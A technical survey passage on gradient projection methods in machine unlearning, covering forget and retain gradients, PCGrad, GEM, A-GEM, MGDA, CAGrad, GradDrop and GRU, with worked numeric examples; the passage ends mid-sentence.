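# Gradient projection in machine unlearning: task subspaces and gradient surgery

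## Unlearning, shared parameters and orthogonal projection

Machine unlearning modifies a trained model so that it no longer shows the influence of chosen data or knowledge. This is usually done through further training. The developer computes the gradient of a loss, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter changes, and moves the parameters a small distance along or against it. Because the model uses the same parameters for everything else it does, unlearning tends to damage abilities that were meant to be kept. Gradient projection methods aim to limit that damage. The most common form splits each update into a part that would disturb retained behaviour and a part orthogonal to it, then discards the first part.

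Much of the demand for unlearning comes from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to deletion, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, read as covering information a model has absorbed from training samples. Owners of copyrighted books and articles have a similar interest in deletion. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue on safety grounds for removing knowledge that would help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Removal protects against people who get round a model's refusals, because refusal training leaves the knowledge in place. They concede that much of this knowledge is dual-use, and that removing it may hurt defenders as much as attackers.

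### What counts as forgetting

The forget set is the data whose influence the developer wants to remove. The retain set is the data on which behaviour should stay the same, in principle all the rest of the training data. The standard for success is a model retrained from scratch on the retain set alone, because it has never learned from the forget set. Retraining usually takes too much computation to do on request, and *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks* (Hoang, Rana and colleagues, 2023) adds that the old training data may no longer exist, because privacy rules limit how long a company may store it.

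A model retrained without the forget set can still perform well on it. Hoang and colleagues retrained an image classifier without 500 pictures from one class of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. It misclassified 9.3 per cent of the excluded pictures, against 9.8 per cent of ordinary test pictures. An unlearned classifier that got all 500 wrong would therefore not have matched the retrained one, and its errors would have hinted that the pictures had once been in the training data. Membership inference, which Shokri, Stronati and colleagues defined in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), is the attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. A low loss on the record suggests that it was. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that, after unlearning, an abnormally high loss is also a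 clue.

For hazardous knowledge, the aim is to erase as much as possible. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls this "full removal" and distinguishes it from "influence removal", which tries to match the retrained model. Most work on large language models leans towards full removal in practice. The retain set in this work is also a stand-in for the knowledge the model should keep. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, builds one from text close in topic to the forget set and general text from Wikipedia. Protection computed from such a sample covers other knowledge only to the extent that the sample represents it.

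A few benchmarks recur in this literature:

- TOFU consists of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, fine-tune a model on all of them, ask for 1, 5 or 10 per cent back, and compare the result statistically with a model that saw only the rest. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes it as the de facto testbed for language models.
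- WMDP, from Li and colleagues, uses four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Guessing scores 25 per cent, so full removal would bring accuracy down to about there.
- MMLU is a 57-subject multiple-choice test from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. Unlearning researchers pair it with WMDP to check that general knowledge survives.
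- MUSE covers news articles and the Harry Potter books, and scores verbatim recall, factual recall, privacy leakage, retained utility, large forget sets and repeated requests.
- RWKU, from Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, targets 200 famous people, supplies neither a forget corpus nor a retain corpus, and probes neighbouring facts for side effects.

### Three basic objectives

Gradient ascent is the simplest way to unlearn. Ordinary training lowers the loss on a text by making each next word more probable. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set in an attempt to reverse the original training, but nothing in the method makes it stop. In ordinary training the gradient shrinks as the model fits the data, but Zhang and colleagues show for a simple classifier that the ascent gradient on an already forgotten example stays roughly the same size, so the parameters keep drifting.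 They call the result catastrophic collapse. Utility quickly drops to zero, the outputs turn to gibberish, and even the resemblance to the retrained model on the forget set improves only briefly before it gets worse.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* that gradient ascent reduced accuracy on WMDP's hazardous biosecurity questions from 64.4 to 24.7 per cent. It also reduced MMLU accuracy from 59.8 to 24.7 per cent, which left the model at about chance on both tests.

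Gradient difference adds a counterweight. Write L_f for the average training loss on the forget set and L_r for the average loss on the retain set. The method minimises

−L_f + λL_r,

so every step ascends on forget data and descends on retain data, with a fixed weight λ between them. This is the plain weighted sum that any projection method has to beat. Maini and colleagues, who set λ to 1, found it better than ascent alone. The results of Xiao and colleagues are mixed. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions the retain term lifted final MMLU from 26.6 to 55.6, close to the original, while on biosecurity it finished at 25.1 and the model was as broken as before.

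Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed, changes the forgetting term itself. Its gradient is the ascent gradient with each example multiplied by a weight

w = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β),

where p is the probability the model now gives the answer, p₀ the probability it gave before unlearning, and β a positive constant. At the start p equals p₀ and the weight is 1. With β = 1, an answer that has become a hundred times less likely has a weight of about 0.02, so it almost stops pushing on the parameters. For logistic regression Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, and only with its logarithm under NPO. On TOFU, NPO with a retain loss was the only method they tried that achieved meaningful forgetting of 10 per cent of the authors and kept most of the model's utility.

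Slower drift can still go in a harmful direction. When Xiao and colleagues ran NPO without a retain term on the biosecurity questions, the model's MMLU score ended at 30.8.

### How a forgetting step reaches the retain set

Put all the model's parameters in one long list θ, and let d be a small step. The retain loss then changes by

L_r(θ + d) − L_r(θ) ≈ g_r·d.

Here g_r, the retain gradient, is the gradient of L_r at θ, and the dot is the inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. The formula is first-order, so it leaves out effects that grow with the square of the step size.

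Language models process all text with the same weight matrices. If forget and retain data relied on separate parameters, a forgetting step would be zero wherever g_r was not, and the inner product of the step and g_r would be zero. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a gradient computed on forget data also contains components for general language ability. Wang and colleagues tracked the inner product during a gradient ascent run on 5 per cent of TOFU. The estimated harm to retained data was similar in scale and trend to the estimated effect on the forget data, so the steps raised both losses at about the same rate.

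Unlearning does the most damage to knowledge closely related to what is being removed. When Maini and colleagues applied gradient difference to the same 5 per cent, answers about the other invented authors became much worse, answers about real authors worsened less, and answers about general world facts stayed roughly the same.

Papers define the forget gradient differently, which can change the sign of its inner product with the retain gradient g_r. Throughout, g_f is the gradient of the ordinary training loss on the forget set, so gradient ascent moves along g_f. The unlearning gradient g_u is the gradient of the objective that the method minimises, so the update moves along −g_u. For gradient ascent, g_u = −g_f. Two gradients conflict when the optimiser is descending both and their inner product is negative. Unlearning and retention therefore conflict when g_u·g_r < 0, which for gradient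 ascent is equivalent to g_f·g_r > 0.

*MAAT* (Yagnik, Gaur and colleagues, 2026) defines g_f this way and tests for g_f·g_r > 0. Xiao and colleagues use g_f for the gradient of the objective they lower, so they test for the same situation with g_f·g_r < 0. *GRU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes g_u and also tests for a negative product, although its printed approximation for the retain loss adds the step that its update rule subtracts. The geometry is identical in all three, but a programmer who pairs the gradient from one paper with a test that assumes the opposite sign will project exactly when there is no conflict and leave the harmful steps unchanged.

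In a model with two parameters, let the forget-loss gradient be g_f = (3, 4) and the retain-loss gradient be g_r = (2, 0). An ascent step on the forget loss with step size 0.1 moves the parameters by d = (0.3, 0.4). This raises the forget loss by 3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.5, as intended, but it also raises the retain loss by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, which is interference. The unlearning gradient g_u = (−3, −4) conflicts with g_r because their dot product, g_u·g_r = −6, is negative.

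Now remove from g_f the part that lies along g_r. That part is

(g_f·g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r = (6/4)(2, 0) = (3, 0),

where ‖g_r‖ is the length of g_r. What remains is (0, 4). An ascent step of 0.1 along it moves the parameters by (0, 0.4), the retain loss does not change to first order, and the forget loss rises by 1.6.

The projected step keeps a fraction 1 − cos²φ of the first-order gain in forgetting, where φ is the angle between g_f and g_r. Here cos φ is 0.6, so projection removes 36 per cent of that gain. It removes almost none when the gradients are nearly perpendicular and all of it when they are parallel.

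On the same numbers, gradient difference with λ = 1 takes the step 0.1 × (g_f − g_r) = (0.1, 0.4), which raises the forget loss by 1.9 and the retain loss by 0.2. With λ = 1.5 the step is (0, 0.4), the same as the projected step. Projecting away from one gradient is therefore equivalent to gradient difference with a weight of g_f·g_r / ‖g_r‖², recomputed at every step to cancel the first-order effect on the retain loss. Whether this does better than a carefully tuned constant weight has to be tested experimentally.

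PCGrad, the multi-task method that several unlearning papers adapt, projects only when the two goals conflict. Otherwise, the shared component of the step helps both goals, so removing it would be wasteful.

### Projection onto a subspace

A retain gradient is an average over examples, so a step that leaves the average loss unchanged to first order can still raise the loss on some of them. Suppose a model has three parameters, a forget gradient g_f = (3, 4, 1), and two retained examples with gradients (2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). Projecting g_f away from their average, (1.5, 0.5, 0), leaves (−0.9, 2.7, 1). To first order, an ascent step of 0.1 along that vector lowers the loss on the first example by 0.18 and raises it on the second by 0.18. To protect both examples, the update has to be orthogonal to the subspace spanned by their gradients.

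The set of all weighted combinations of some vectors is a subspace. Choose vectors of length one, at right angles to each other, that span it, and place them side by side as the columns of a matrix U. This is an orthonormal basis, and UᵀU = I, the identity matrix. The matrix

P = UUᵀ

projects any vector v onto the subspace: Uᵀv gives the coordinates of v along the chosen directions, and multiplying by U turns those coordinates back into a vector of full length. The complement I − P keeps the rest. The two pieces Pv and (I − P)v add up to v and stand at right angles, and projecting a second time changes nothing, so P² = P. When the subspace has only one direction, g_r/‖g_r‖, applying I − P reproduces the calculation with two parameters above.

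For the two retained examples, U has columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and I − P reduces g_f to (0, 0, 1). Neither retained loss changes to first order, but the forget loss rises by only 0.1, compared with 0.91 after projection away from the average and 2.6 for the raw step. Each independent direction added to the subspace protects more but can only reduce how much a step raises the forget loss.

Unlearning methods use both components of the split, Pv and (I − P)v. Keeping (I − P)v stops updates from using a protected subspace, which is a set of directions estimated from retained data. Keeping Pv confines an update to a task subspace, the directions reserved for one task.

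For a model with seven billion parameters, P would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to store in practice. Instead, one can store U and compute U(Uᵀv), or work one layer at a time. Hoang and colleagues work layer by layer, replacing each layer's gradient matrix G with G − GMMᵀ, where the orthonormal columns of M span the main directions of that layer's inputs on retained data.

### LoRA

A developer can also make the vectors shorter by training fewer numbers. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), freezes a pretrained weight matrix W₀ and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

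W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ has m rows and n columns, B is m × r and A is r × n, with the rank r far smaller than m or n. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero and A at random values, so the model's behaviour is initially unchanged. After training, the developer can add BA to W₀ and run the model at its original speed. Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

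In unlearning with LoRA, g_f and g_r are gradients over only the entries of A and B, and the formulas above apply unchanged. Yagnik and colleagues project these gradients while the base model stays frozen. The small size of the update does not by itself protect retained text, because the product BA can alter a layer's output for any input that A does not map to zero. A forgetting step in the adapter can therefore conflict with retention, as can a step in the full weights.

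## How PCGrad settles conflicts between tasks

Multi-task learning trains one model on several tasks at once, such as labelling the objects in a photograph and estimating how far away they are. Each task i has its own loss L_i, and training lowers the sum L = L₁ + L₂ + … over parameters that the tasks share. The gradient of L is g = g₁ + g₂ + …, where g_i is the gradient of L_i. Sharing parameters can reduce the data needed, but a jointly trained model sometimes does worse on its tasks than separate models would. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* to address this. Unlearning becomes a two-task problem once forgetting and retention each have a loss to lower, with gradients g_u and g_r.

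### When conflict does harm

Yu and colleagues do not treat conflict as harmful in itself. Even when two tasks disagree, the summed gradient is the steepest way down for the summed loss. Their hypothesis is that conflict does damage when it coincides with two other conditions, a combination they call the "tragic triad":

- Conflict: cos φ < 0, where φ is the angle between the two task gradients.
- Unequal size: the similarity Φ = 2‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ / (‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²) is far below 1. It equals 1 when the gradients have the same length and approaches 0 as one comes to dominate.
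- High curvature: the summed loss bends sharply upwards along g, so the slope at the start of a step is a poor guide to where the step ends. The measure is the average of gᵀ(∇²L)g between the old and new parameters, where ∇²L is the matrix of second derivatives.

A model with one parameter x shows the effect. Let L₁ = 10x² and L₂ = −x. At x = 1, the gradients are 20 and −1, so they conflict, and Φ is about 0.1. A gradient descent step on the summed loss, with a step size of 0.1, moves x to −0.9. Based on the slope at x = 1, the first task's loss should fall by 38, but it falls by only 1.9 because the step overshoots the minimum at x = 0. The second task's loss rises by 1.9, so the total loss does not change.

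Yu and colleagues gave a similar example with two parameters and two curved valleys. Adam, a common optimiser that scales the step for each parameter, stalled on a valley floor. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) tried a modified version of this problem from five starting points in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*. Adam alone got stuck from two of them, but with PCGrad it got through from all five.

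### The algorithm

One PCGrad update goes as follows.

1. Compute the gradient g_i of every task in the batch, and make a working copy ĝ_i of each.
2. Take a task i and go through the other tasks j in random order. If ĝ_i·g_j < 0, replace ĝ_i with ĝ_i − (ĝ_i·g_j / ‖g_j‖²) g_j. Otherwise leave it alone.
3. Repeat step 2 for every task i.
4. Add up the ĝ_i and give the total to the optimiser in place of g.

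The replacement in step 2 is the introduction's projection away from a single gradient. The test compares the working copy of task i's gradient, which earlier projections may have changed, with the original gradient of task j. PCGrad applies this procedure to each task in turn, so when two tasks conflict, each gradient loses the part that opposes the other. PCGrad has no settings of its own to tune. Liu and colleagues' pseudo-code averages the ĝ_i instead of adding them, which under plain gradient descent is the same as using a smaller learning rate.

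Take g₁ = (2, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). Their inner product is −2, so they conflict. The plain sum is (1, 1), and its inner product with g₂ is zero: to first order, a step along it does nothing for task 2. PCGrad changes both gradients:

ĝ₁ = (2, 0) + (2/2)(−1, 1) = (1, 1),

ĝ₂ = (−1, 1) + (2/4)(2, 0) = (0, 1).

The update is (1, 2). Subtracting it from the parameters with step size 0.1 lowers the first loss by 0.2, as the plain sum does, and also lowers the second by 0.1.

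The same update can be written as 1.5g₁ + 2g₂. For two conflicting tasks, the PCGrad update is always a weighted sum of the gradients. Task i has weight 1 + |g₁·g₂| / ‖g_i‖², so the shorter gradient gets the larger boost. Each task keeps a fraction 1 − cos²φ of the first-order gain it would get from its own gradient alone, which is half in this example. The update is also longer than the plain sum (2.24 against 1.41), so some of its advantage comes from the bigger step. Per unit of length, the plain sum lowers the total loss slightly faster.

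With two tasks, PCGrad's update cannot raise either loss to first order. This guarantee does not hold for three tasks, because a later projection can restore a conflict that an earlier one removed, or create a new one. Suppose g₁ = (1, 0, −4), g₂ = (0, 1, 0) and g₃ = (0, −1, 1), and PCGrad compares task 1 with task 2 and then with task 3. The inner product of g₁ and g₂ is zero, so the first comparison leaves g₁ unchanged. Projecting g₁ away from g₃ then gives (1, −2, −2), which conflicts with g₂. The other two altered gradients do not fully offset this conflict, and the final update has an inner product of −1.5 with g₂. Task 2 gets worse, although the plain sum of the gradients would have left it unchanged to first order and a small step against (10, 1, 2) would have improved all three tasks.

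*Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Quinton and Rey, 2024) avoids this with a rule called UPGrad, which projects each gradient onto the set of directions that conflict with no task, then averages the results. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu, Ho and Yu, 2026) proves that training approaches a point where no small step can improve every task, provided that the losses are smooth, the step size is suitable, and every update is a weighted average of the task gradients and conflicts with none of them.

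PCGrad uses a random order to avoid systematically favouring some tasks. Yu and colleagues found that random order did significantly better than a fixed order on a benchmark with 50 tasks. Liu and colleagues take this dependence on order as a hint that removing the "conflicting" part of a gradient may not always be right.

### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 1 of Yu and colleagues covers two convex losses, whose graphs curve upwards like a bowl. Let M be an upper limit on how fast the gradient of L can change. With a step size t of at most 1/M, PCGrad converges either to the minimum of L or to a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed. The proof shows that a step taken under conflict lowers L by at least

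½ t (1 − cos²φ) ‖g‖².

This is positive unless g = 0, which happens at the minimum, or cos φ = −1. The guaranteed progress approaches zero as the gradients become more opposed, and when they are exactly opposed, each projection removes the whole gradient. With g₁ = (2, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 0), PCGrad stops even though the plain sum (1, 0) would still reduce the total loss.

Yu and colleagues expect this to be rare, since gradients from random batches are noisy and seldom point in exactly opposite directions. Their learning curves showed no such slowdown. Liu and colleagues take it more seriously. A point is Pareto stationary when some non-negatively weighted average of the task gradients is zero, so that no small step improves every task to first order. There are usually many such points, with very different trade-offs between the tasks. In their two-parameter experiment, PCGrad reached different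 Pareto stationary points depending on where it started, and the method gave the user no way to choose among them.

Theorem 2 drops convexity and compares a single PCGrad step with a single plain step. Let m be a lower limit on the curvature along g, on the same scale as M, and let

ξ = (1 − cos²φ) ‖g₁ − g₂‖² / ‖g₁ + g₂‖².

PCGrad then ends with a summed loss no higher than the plain step's if

- cos φ ≤ −Φ, so the conflict is strong relative to the similarity in size;
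- m ≥ ξM, so the curvature is high;
- t ≥ 2/(m − ξM), so the step is large.

Theorem 2 applies only when t is at least 2/m, and a plain step that large overshoots so far that it does not lower the summed loss. The one-parameter example is exactly at this limit, with m = 20 and t = 0.1. The theorem therefore shows only that PCGrad does no worse than a plain step that fails to lower the loss, and a smaller learning rate would also have prevented that failure. No step size meets the conditions of both theorems, because 2/m is always larger than 1/M.

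An appendix adds a case for milder conflict, where −Φ ≤ cos φ < 0, the curvature is lower and the step size is below an upper limit. The gradients (2, 0) and (−1, 1) meet the condition on cos φ, since cos φ is −0.71 and −Φ is −0.94.

Yu and colleagues tested whether the triad occurs in practice by tracking the first 100 iterations of training a simulated robot arm to reach for a target and to press a button. Curvature stayed positive and grew. When the gradients conflicted, the condition cos φ ≤ −Φ held most of the time until the PCGrad run began to learn the button task, and less often afterwards. This supports their account of why early training stalls. They checked conflict, relative size and curvature, but not the step-size condition.

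### The experiments

PCGrad gave moderate gains in its first tests with images. Yu and colleagues split CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, into 20 tasks by its broad categories, with 2,500 training pictures each. Separate networks reached 67.7 per cent accuracy, while one shared network with PCGrad reached 71 per cent. PCGrad also raised the accuracy of a routing network, which learns to send each task through different modules, from 74.7 to 77.5 per cent.

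NYUv2 is a dataset of indoor scenes with three tasks: dividing each picture into 13 kinds of object, estimating depth, and predicting which way each surface faces. Adding PCGrad to MTAN, an attention-based network, gave the best score on eight of nine measures. The overlap between predicted and true object regions rose from 17.67 to 20.17 per cent, while the error in depth barely changed. Training losses fell at about the same rate with or without PCGrad, but with it two of the three tasks ended with a lower loss on held-out pictures. Yu and colleagues concluded that in supervised learning PCGrad acts more like a regulariser, which improves performance on new data, than like a faster optimiser.

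PCGrad's largest gains came in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Meta-World's MT10 and MT50 benchmarks contain 10 and 50 simulated robot-arm tasks. PCGrad combined with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, solved all of MT10 and about 70 per cent of MT50. A single policy trained without PCGrad learned less than half of the tasks on either benchmark. Separate policies for each task eventually matched PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more samples on MT10 and 15 million more on MT50.

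Two further experiments help explain PCGrad's gains. In the first, Yu and colleagues applied only PCGrad's change to the gradient's direction, keeping the original length, and then only its change to the length, keeping the original direction. Both versions did worse than the full method, and changing only the length did much worse. In the second, they compared PCGrad with a penalty that pushes the cosine between task gradients towards zero, whether it is positive or negative. PCGrad did much better, which supports leaving gradients unchanged when they don't conflict.

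Liu and colleagues later got less favourable results for PCGrad, with success rates of 72 per cent on MT10 and 50 per cent on MT50. The plain multi-task policy reached 49 and 36 per cent, and separate policies for each task reached 90 and 74 per cent. Liu and colleagues trained for 2 million steps, whereas the original runs took 5 million and 20 million to converge, so the results are not directly comparable.

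On NYUv2, MTAN with equal loss weights performed on average 5.59 per cent worse than separate models, and adding PCGrad reduced this shortfall to 3.97 per cent. With uncertainty weighting, a standard method that adjusts the loss weights during training, the shortfall was 0.75 per cent without PCGrad and 1.04 per cent with it. But on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, adding PCGrad to uncertainty weighting cut the shortfall from 9.48 to 7.26 per cent. Changing the weights alone could provide most of the improvement on both datasets, and later studies found that well-tuned fixed weights could match PCGrad and related methods.

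PCGrad also slows training and uses more memory. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) notes that almost all methods of this kind need one backward pass per task to get separate gradients. In the supervised experiments of Yu and colleagues, training with PCGrad took 12 hours instead of 8 and used up to 10 GB of memory instead of 6. With many tasks, the projections also become slow because they run one after another. Liu and colleagues timed a PCGrad update at 9.7 seconds on MT10 and 59.8 seconds on MT50. Unlearning usually involves only two gradients, so the main added computation is the extra backward pass.

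### GEM and A-GEM: protecting earlier tasks

Gradient projection was already in use in continual learning, where a model learns tasks one after another and tends to forget the old ones. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, keep a small memory of examples from each past task. Their method, GEM, computes the gradient g_k of the loss on each task's memory. If the new task's gradient g conflicts with any of them, GEM replaces it with the nearest vector g̃ that conflicts with none:

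minimise ½‖g − g̃‖² subject to g̃·g_k ≥ 0 for every past task k.

This is a quadratic program, a problem with a squared objective and linear constraints. In this form it has as many unknowns as the network has parameters, but an equivalent "dual" problem has only one unknown per past task. Stack the past gradients as the rows of a matrix G. GEM finds the vector v with non-negative entries that minimises

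½ vᵀGGᵀv + gᵀGᵀv,

and sets g̃ = g + Gᵀv. The original paper puts a minus sign in front of G, which is inconsistent with the constraints above and would push the update the wrong way. Zhou and Li (2021), in *A Fixed Version of Quadratic Program in Gradient Episodic Memory*, published a corrected derivation of the dual.

GEM's constraints prevent harm to old tasks but still allow improvement, whereas other continual-learning methods block all movement within a protected subspace, even when it would help. In the introduction's three-parameter example, projecting away from the subspace spanned by the retained gradients (2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) left a step that raised the forget loss by only 0.1. GEM changes the unlearning gradient from (−3, −4, −1) to (0.5, −0.5, −1). A descent step of 0.1 along the new gradient raises the forget loss by 0.15, lowers the loss on the first retained example by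 0.1 and leaves the loss on the second unchanged.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested GEM on 20 tasks of recognising handwritten digits, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. After one pass through the tasks in sequence, GEM averaged 86 per cent accuracy, compared with 53 per cent for ordinary training. On 20 tasks built from CIFAR-100, increasing the memory from 200 to 5,120 stored examples raised GEM's final accuracy from 48.7 to 65.4 per cent.

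GEM needs a gradient for every past task at every step. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, replaced all the constraints with one. A-GEM draws a random batch from the whole memory and computes its gradient g_ref. If g·g_ref < 0, the update becomes

g̃ = g − (g·g_ref / ‖g_ref‖²) g_ref.

A-GEM uses the same projection formula as PCGrad and was published two years earlier, but it alters only the new task's gradient. It runs orders of magnitude faster than GEM, but it protects only the average loss over past tasks, while GEM protects each task separately, at least on the stored examples. Chaudhry and colleagues consider this partly an advantage, because GEM may block a step that violates one task's constraint even when the step would improve the average.

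### MGDA, CAGrad and GradDrop: balancing tasks

The multiple gradient descent algorithm, MGDA, came out of optimisation theory, and Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted it to deep networks. It considers all averages of the task gradients with non-negative weights and takes the shortest one:

minimise ‖α₁g₁ + … + α_K g_K‖² subject to α_i ≥ 0 and α₁ + … + α_K = 1.

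If the result is zero, the model is already at a Pareto stationary point. Otherwise, descending along the result improves every task. With two tasks, the weight on g₁ is (g₂ − g₁)·g₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖², clipped to the range 0 to 1. For g₁ = (2, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1), the weight is 0.4 and the update is (0.2, 0.6), which helps both tasks equally.

MGDA's update is never longer than the shortest task gradient, so, as Quinton and Rey point out, it vanishes as any one gradient approaches zero, even if the other tasks are far from optimized. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, with a main task of classifying photographs from 500 labelled examples and two auxiliary tasks, MGDA neglected the main task and cut its accuracy from 67.1 to 49.3 per cent. Unlearning carries the same risk because a model that already fits its retain set well has a small g_r.

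Liu and colleagues designed CAGrad, or conflict-averse gradient descent, to keep the average loss as the goal. Let g₀ be the average of the task gradients. CAGrad chooses the update d that does most for the worst-served task while staying close to g₀:

maximise the smallest g_i·d subject to ‖d − g₀‖ ≤ c‖g₀‖, with 0 ≤ c < 1.

At c = 0, CAGrad is ordinary gradient descent, and as c grows it approaches MGDA. When c is below 1, it provably converges to a stationary point of the average loss, where g₀ is zero, so it does not stop at an arbitrary compromise as PCGrad can. On the two example gradients with c = 0.5, the update is (0.25, 0.75). CAGrad reached 83 per cent on MT10 and reduced the NYUv2 shortfall under equal weights to 0.20 per cent, but Liu and colleagues tuned c for each benchmark, and PCGrad has no such setting.

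GradDrop works on one number at a time instead of on whole vectors. Chen, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Just Pick a Sign*, look at the gradient values that the tasks send to the same position in the network, usually at the last shared layer. For each position they compute

P = ½ (1 + Σg_i / Σ|g_i|),

which is 1 if all the values are positive and 0 if all are negative. In the standard version, GradDrop keeps only the positive values with probability P and only the negative values otherwise, then adds up what remains. If the tasks send 2 and −1, P is two-thirds, so the result is 2 two-thirds of the time and −1 the rest. The average is 1, the same as the plain sum.

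The randomness keeps training from stopping until every task's gradient is zero. Chen and colleagues contrast this with PCGrad on a problem with a single parameter, where any two conflicting gradients point in opposite directions and PCGrad reduces both to zero. PCGrad would also make no progress on the example of 10x² and −x.

The table applies each rule to g₁ = (2, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). A task's gain is the inner product of the update with that task's gradient, or how fast its loss falls per unit of step size. Some rules add gradients and others average them, so the split between tasks is more informative than the totals. For GradDrop, the table treats each of the two parameters as a position.

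| Rule | Update | Gain for task 1 | Gain for task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| PCGrad | (1, 2) | 2 | 1 |
| MGDA | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GradDrop, two times in three | (2, 1) | 4 | −1 |
| GradDrop, one time in three | (−1, 1) | −2 | 2 |
| GEM or A-GEM, learning task 2 and protecting task 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| GEM or A-GEM, learning task 1 and protecting task 2 | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |

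PCGrad, MGDA, CAGrad and GradDrop treat tasks equally, so swapping the two tasks doesn't change the result. GEM and A-GEM give earlier tasks priority by adjusting only the new task's gradient when there is a conflict. Some of the symmetric methods can also be set to favour one objective. GradDrop has a "leak" setting that lets part of a chosen task's gradient through unchanged, and CAGrad can stay close to the gradient of a chosen objective instead of the average gradient.

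Unlearning methods borrow from both groups. In the introduction's two-parameter example, g_u = (−3, −4) and g_r = (2, 0). With retention as the protected task, A-GEM's rule gives the update (0, −4), the same projected step as in the introduction. PCGrad gives (1.28, −4.96). This update forgets at the same first-order rate and also lowers the retain loss, but by only 64 per cent as much as g_r alone would, because PCGrad also removes the part of g_r that conflicts with g_u. A developer who puts retention first may prefer a rule that never changes g_r.

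## Gradient surgery between forgetting and retaining

Forgetting and retaining conflict by design, whereas tasks in multi-task learning conflict by accident and one set of parameters can often serve them all well. The original training lowered the loss on both the forget data and the retain data, and unlearning now has to raise the first without raising the second. *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds that training has already pushed the retain loss about as low as it will go, while optimization of the unlearning objective has not begun. Because MGDA's updates shrink with the smallest gradient, they are small in this setting, and the forgetting may stay unfinished.

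Usually either forgetting or retaining matters more, so most unlearning methods alter only one of the two gradients. They differ in which gradient they alter, whether they project at every step or only when the gradients conflict, whether they project for the whole model at once or for each part separately, and how much conflict they tolerate.

### Which gradient to alter

Altering the unlearning gradient gives priority to retention. *Gradient Surgery for One-shot Unlearning on Generative Model* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2023) was an early application of this approach to image generators. The method removes from g_f its component along g_r and trains for one epoch with the remainder. The update as printed subtracts this remainder from the parameters, which would lower the forget loss instead of raising it. *UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025) writes the same method as an ascent step, which fits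 the method's stated aim.

Bae and colleagues' method achieved only partial forgetting. When they used it to make a model that generated handwritten 1s, 3s and 8s forget the 1s, the share of 1s in its output fell from 34 to 15 per cent, compared with 26 per cent after gradient ascent. Image quality also fell, though less than under gradient ascent. On a model of celebrity faces, the method reduced the share of male faces from 39 to 15 per cent, while gradient ascent produced only noise.

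GRU (gradient rectified unlearning) applies the idea to language models. Wang and colleagues look for the smallest change to the unlearning gradient g_u that removes its conflict with the retain gradient g_r. This is GEM's problem with g_r as the only constraint, so the solution is A-GEM's rule, which subtracts from g_u its component along g_r when g_u·g_r is negative. Wang and colleagues prove that a GRU step leaves the retain loss no higher than an unprojected step would, provided the step size is at most 2/L and the curvature of the retain loss along g_u is at least L sin²φ. Here L is an upper limit on the curvature and φ is the angle between g_u and g_r. The curvature condition is easiest to meet when the gradients are almost opposed, because projection then leaves only a very short step.

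A retain gradient from one small batch is noisy, so GRU projects away from a running average, ḡ_r ← (1 − γ)ḡ_r + γg_r. It also shortens any update longer than a limit τ. When Wang and colleagues used gradient ascent with GRU to remove 5 per cent of TOFU, heavy averaging (γ = 0.01) improved forgetting slightly, but model utility was 0.45, compared with 0.58 without averaging.

GRU uses g_r only as a constraint and never adds it to the update, because Wang and colleagues worry about overfitting to the retain set. When the underlying objective is gradient difference, the projection can therefore remove the effect of the retain term. In the introduction's example, with g_u = (−3, −4) for gradient ascent and g_r = (2, 0), gradient difference with λ = 1 has the gradient (−1, −4). That still conflicts with g_r, so GRU projects it to (0, −4), the same result as for ascent alone. Xiao and colleagues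 instead project the unlearning gradient and then add g_r. With equal weights, their update is (2, −4), which lowers the retain loss but forgets more slowly.

Mandal and Gottwald also tried altering the retain gradient. They compute

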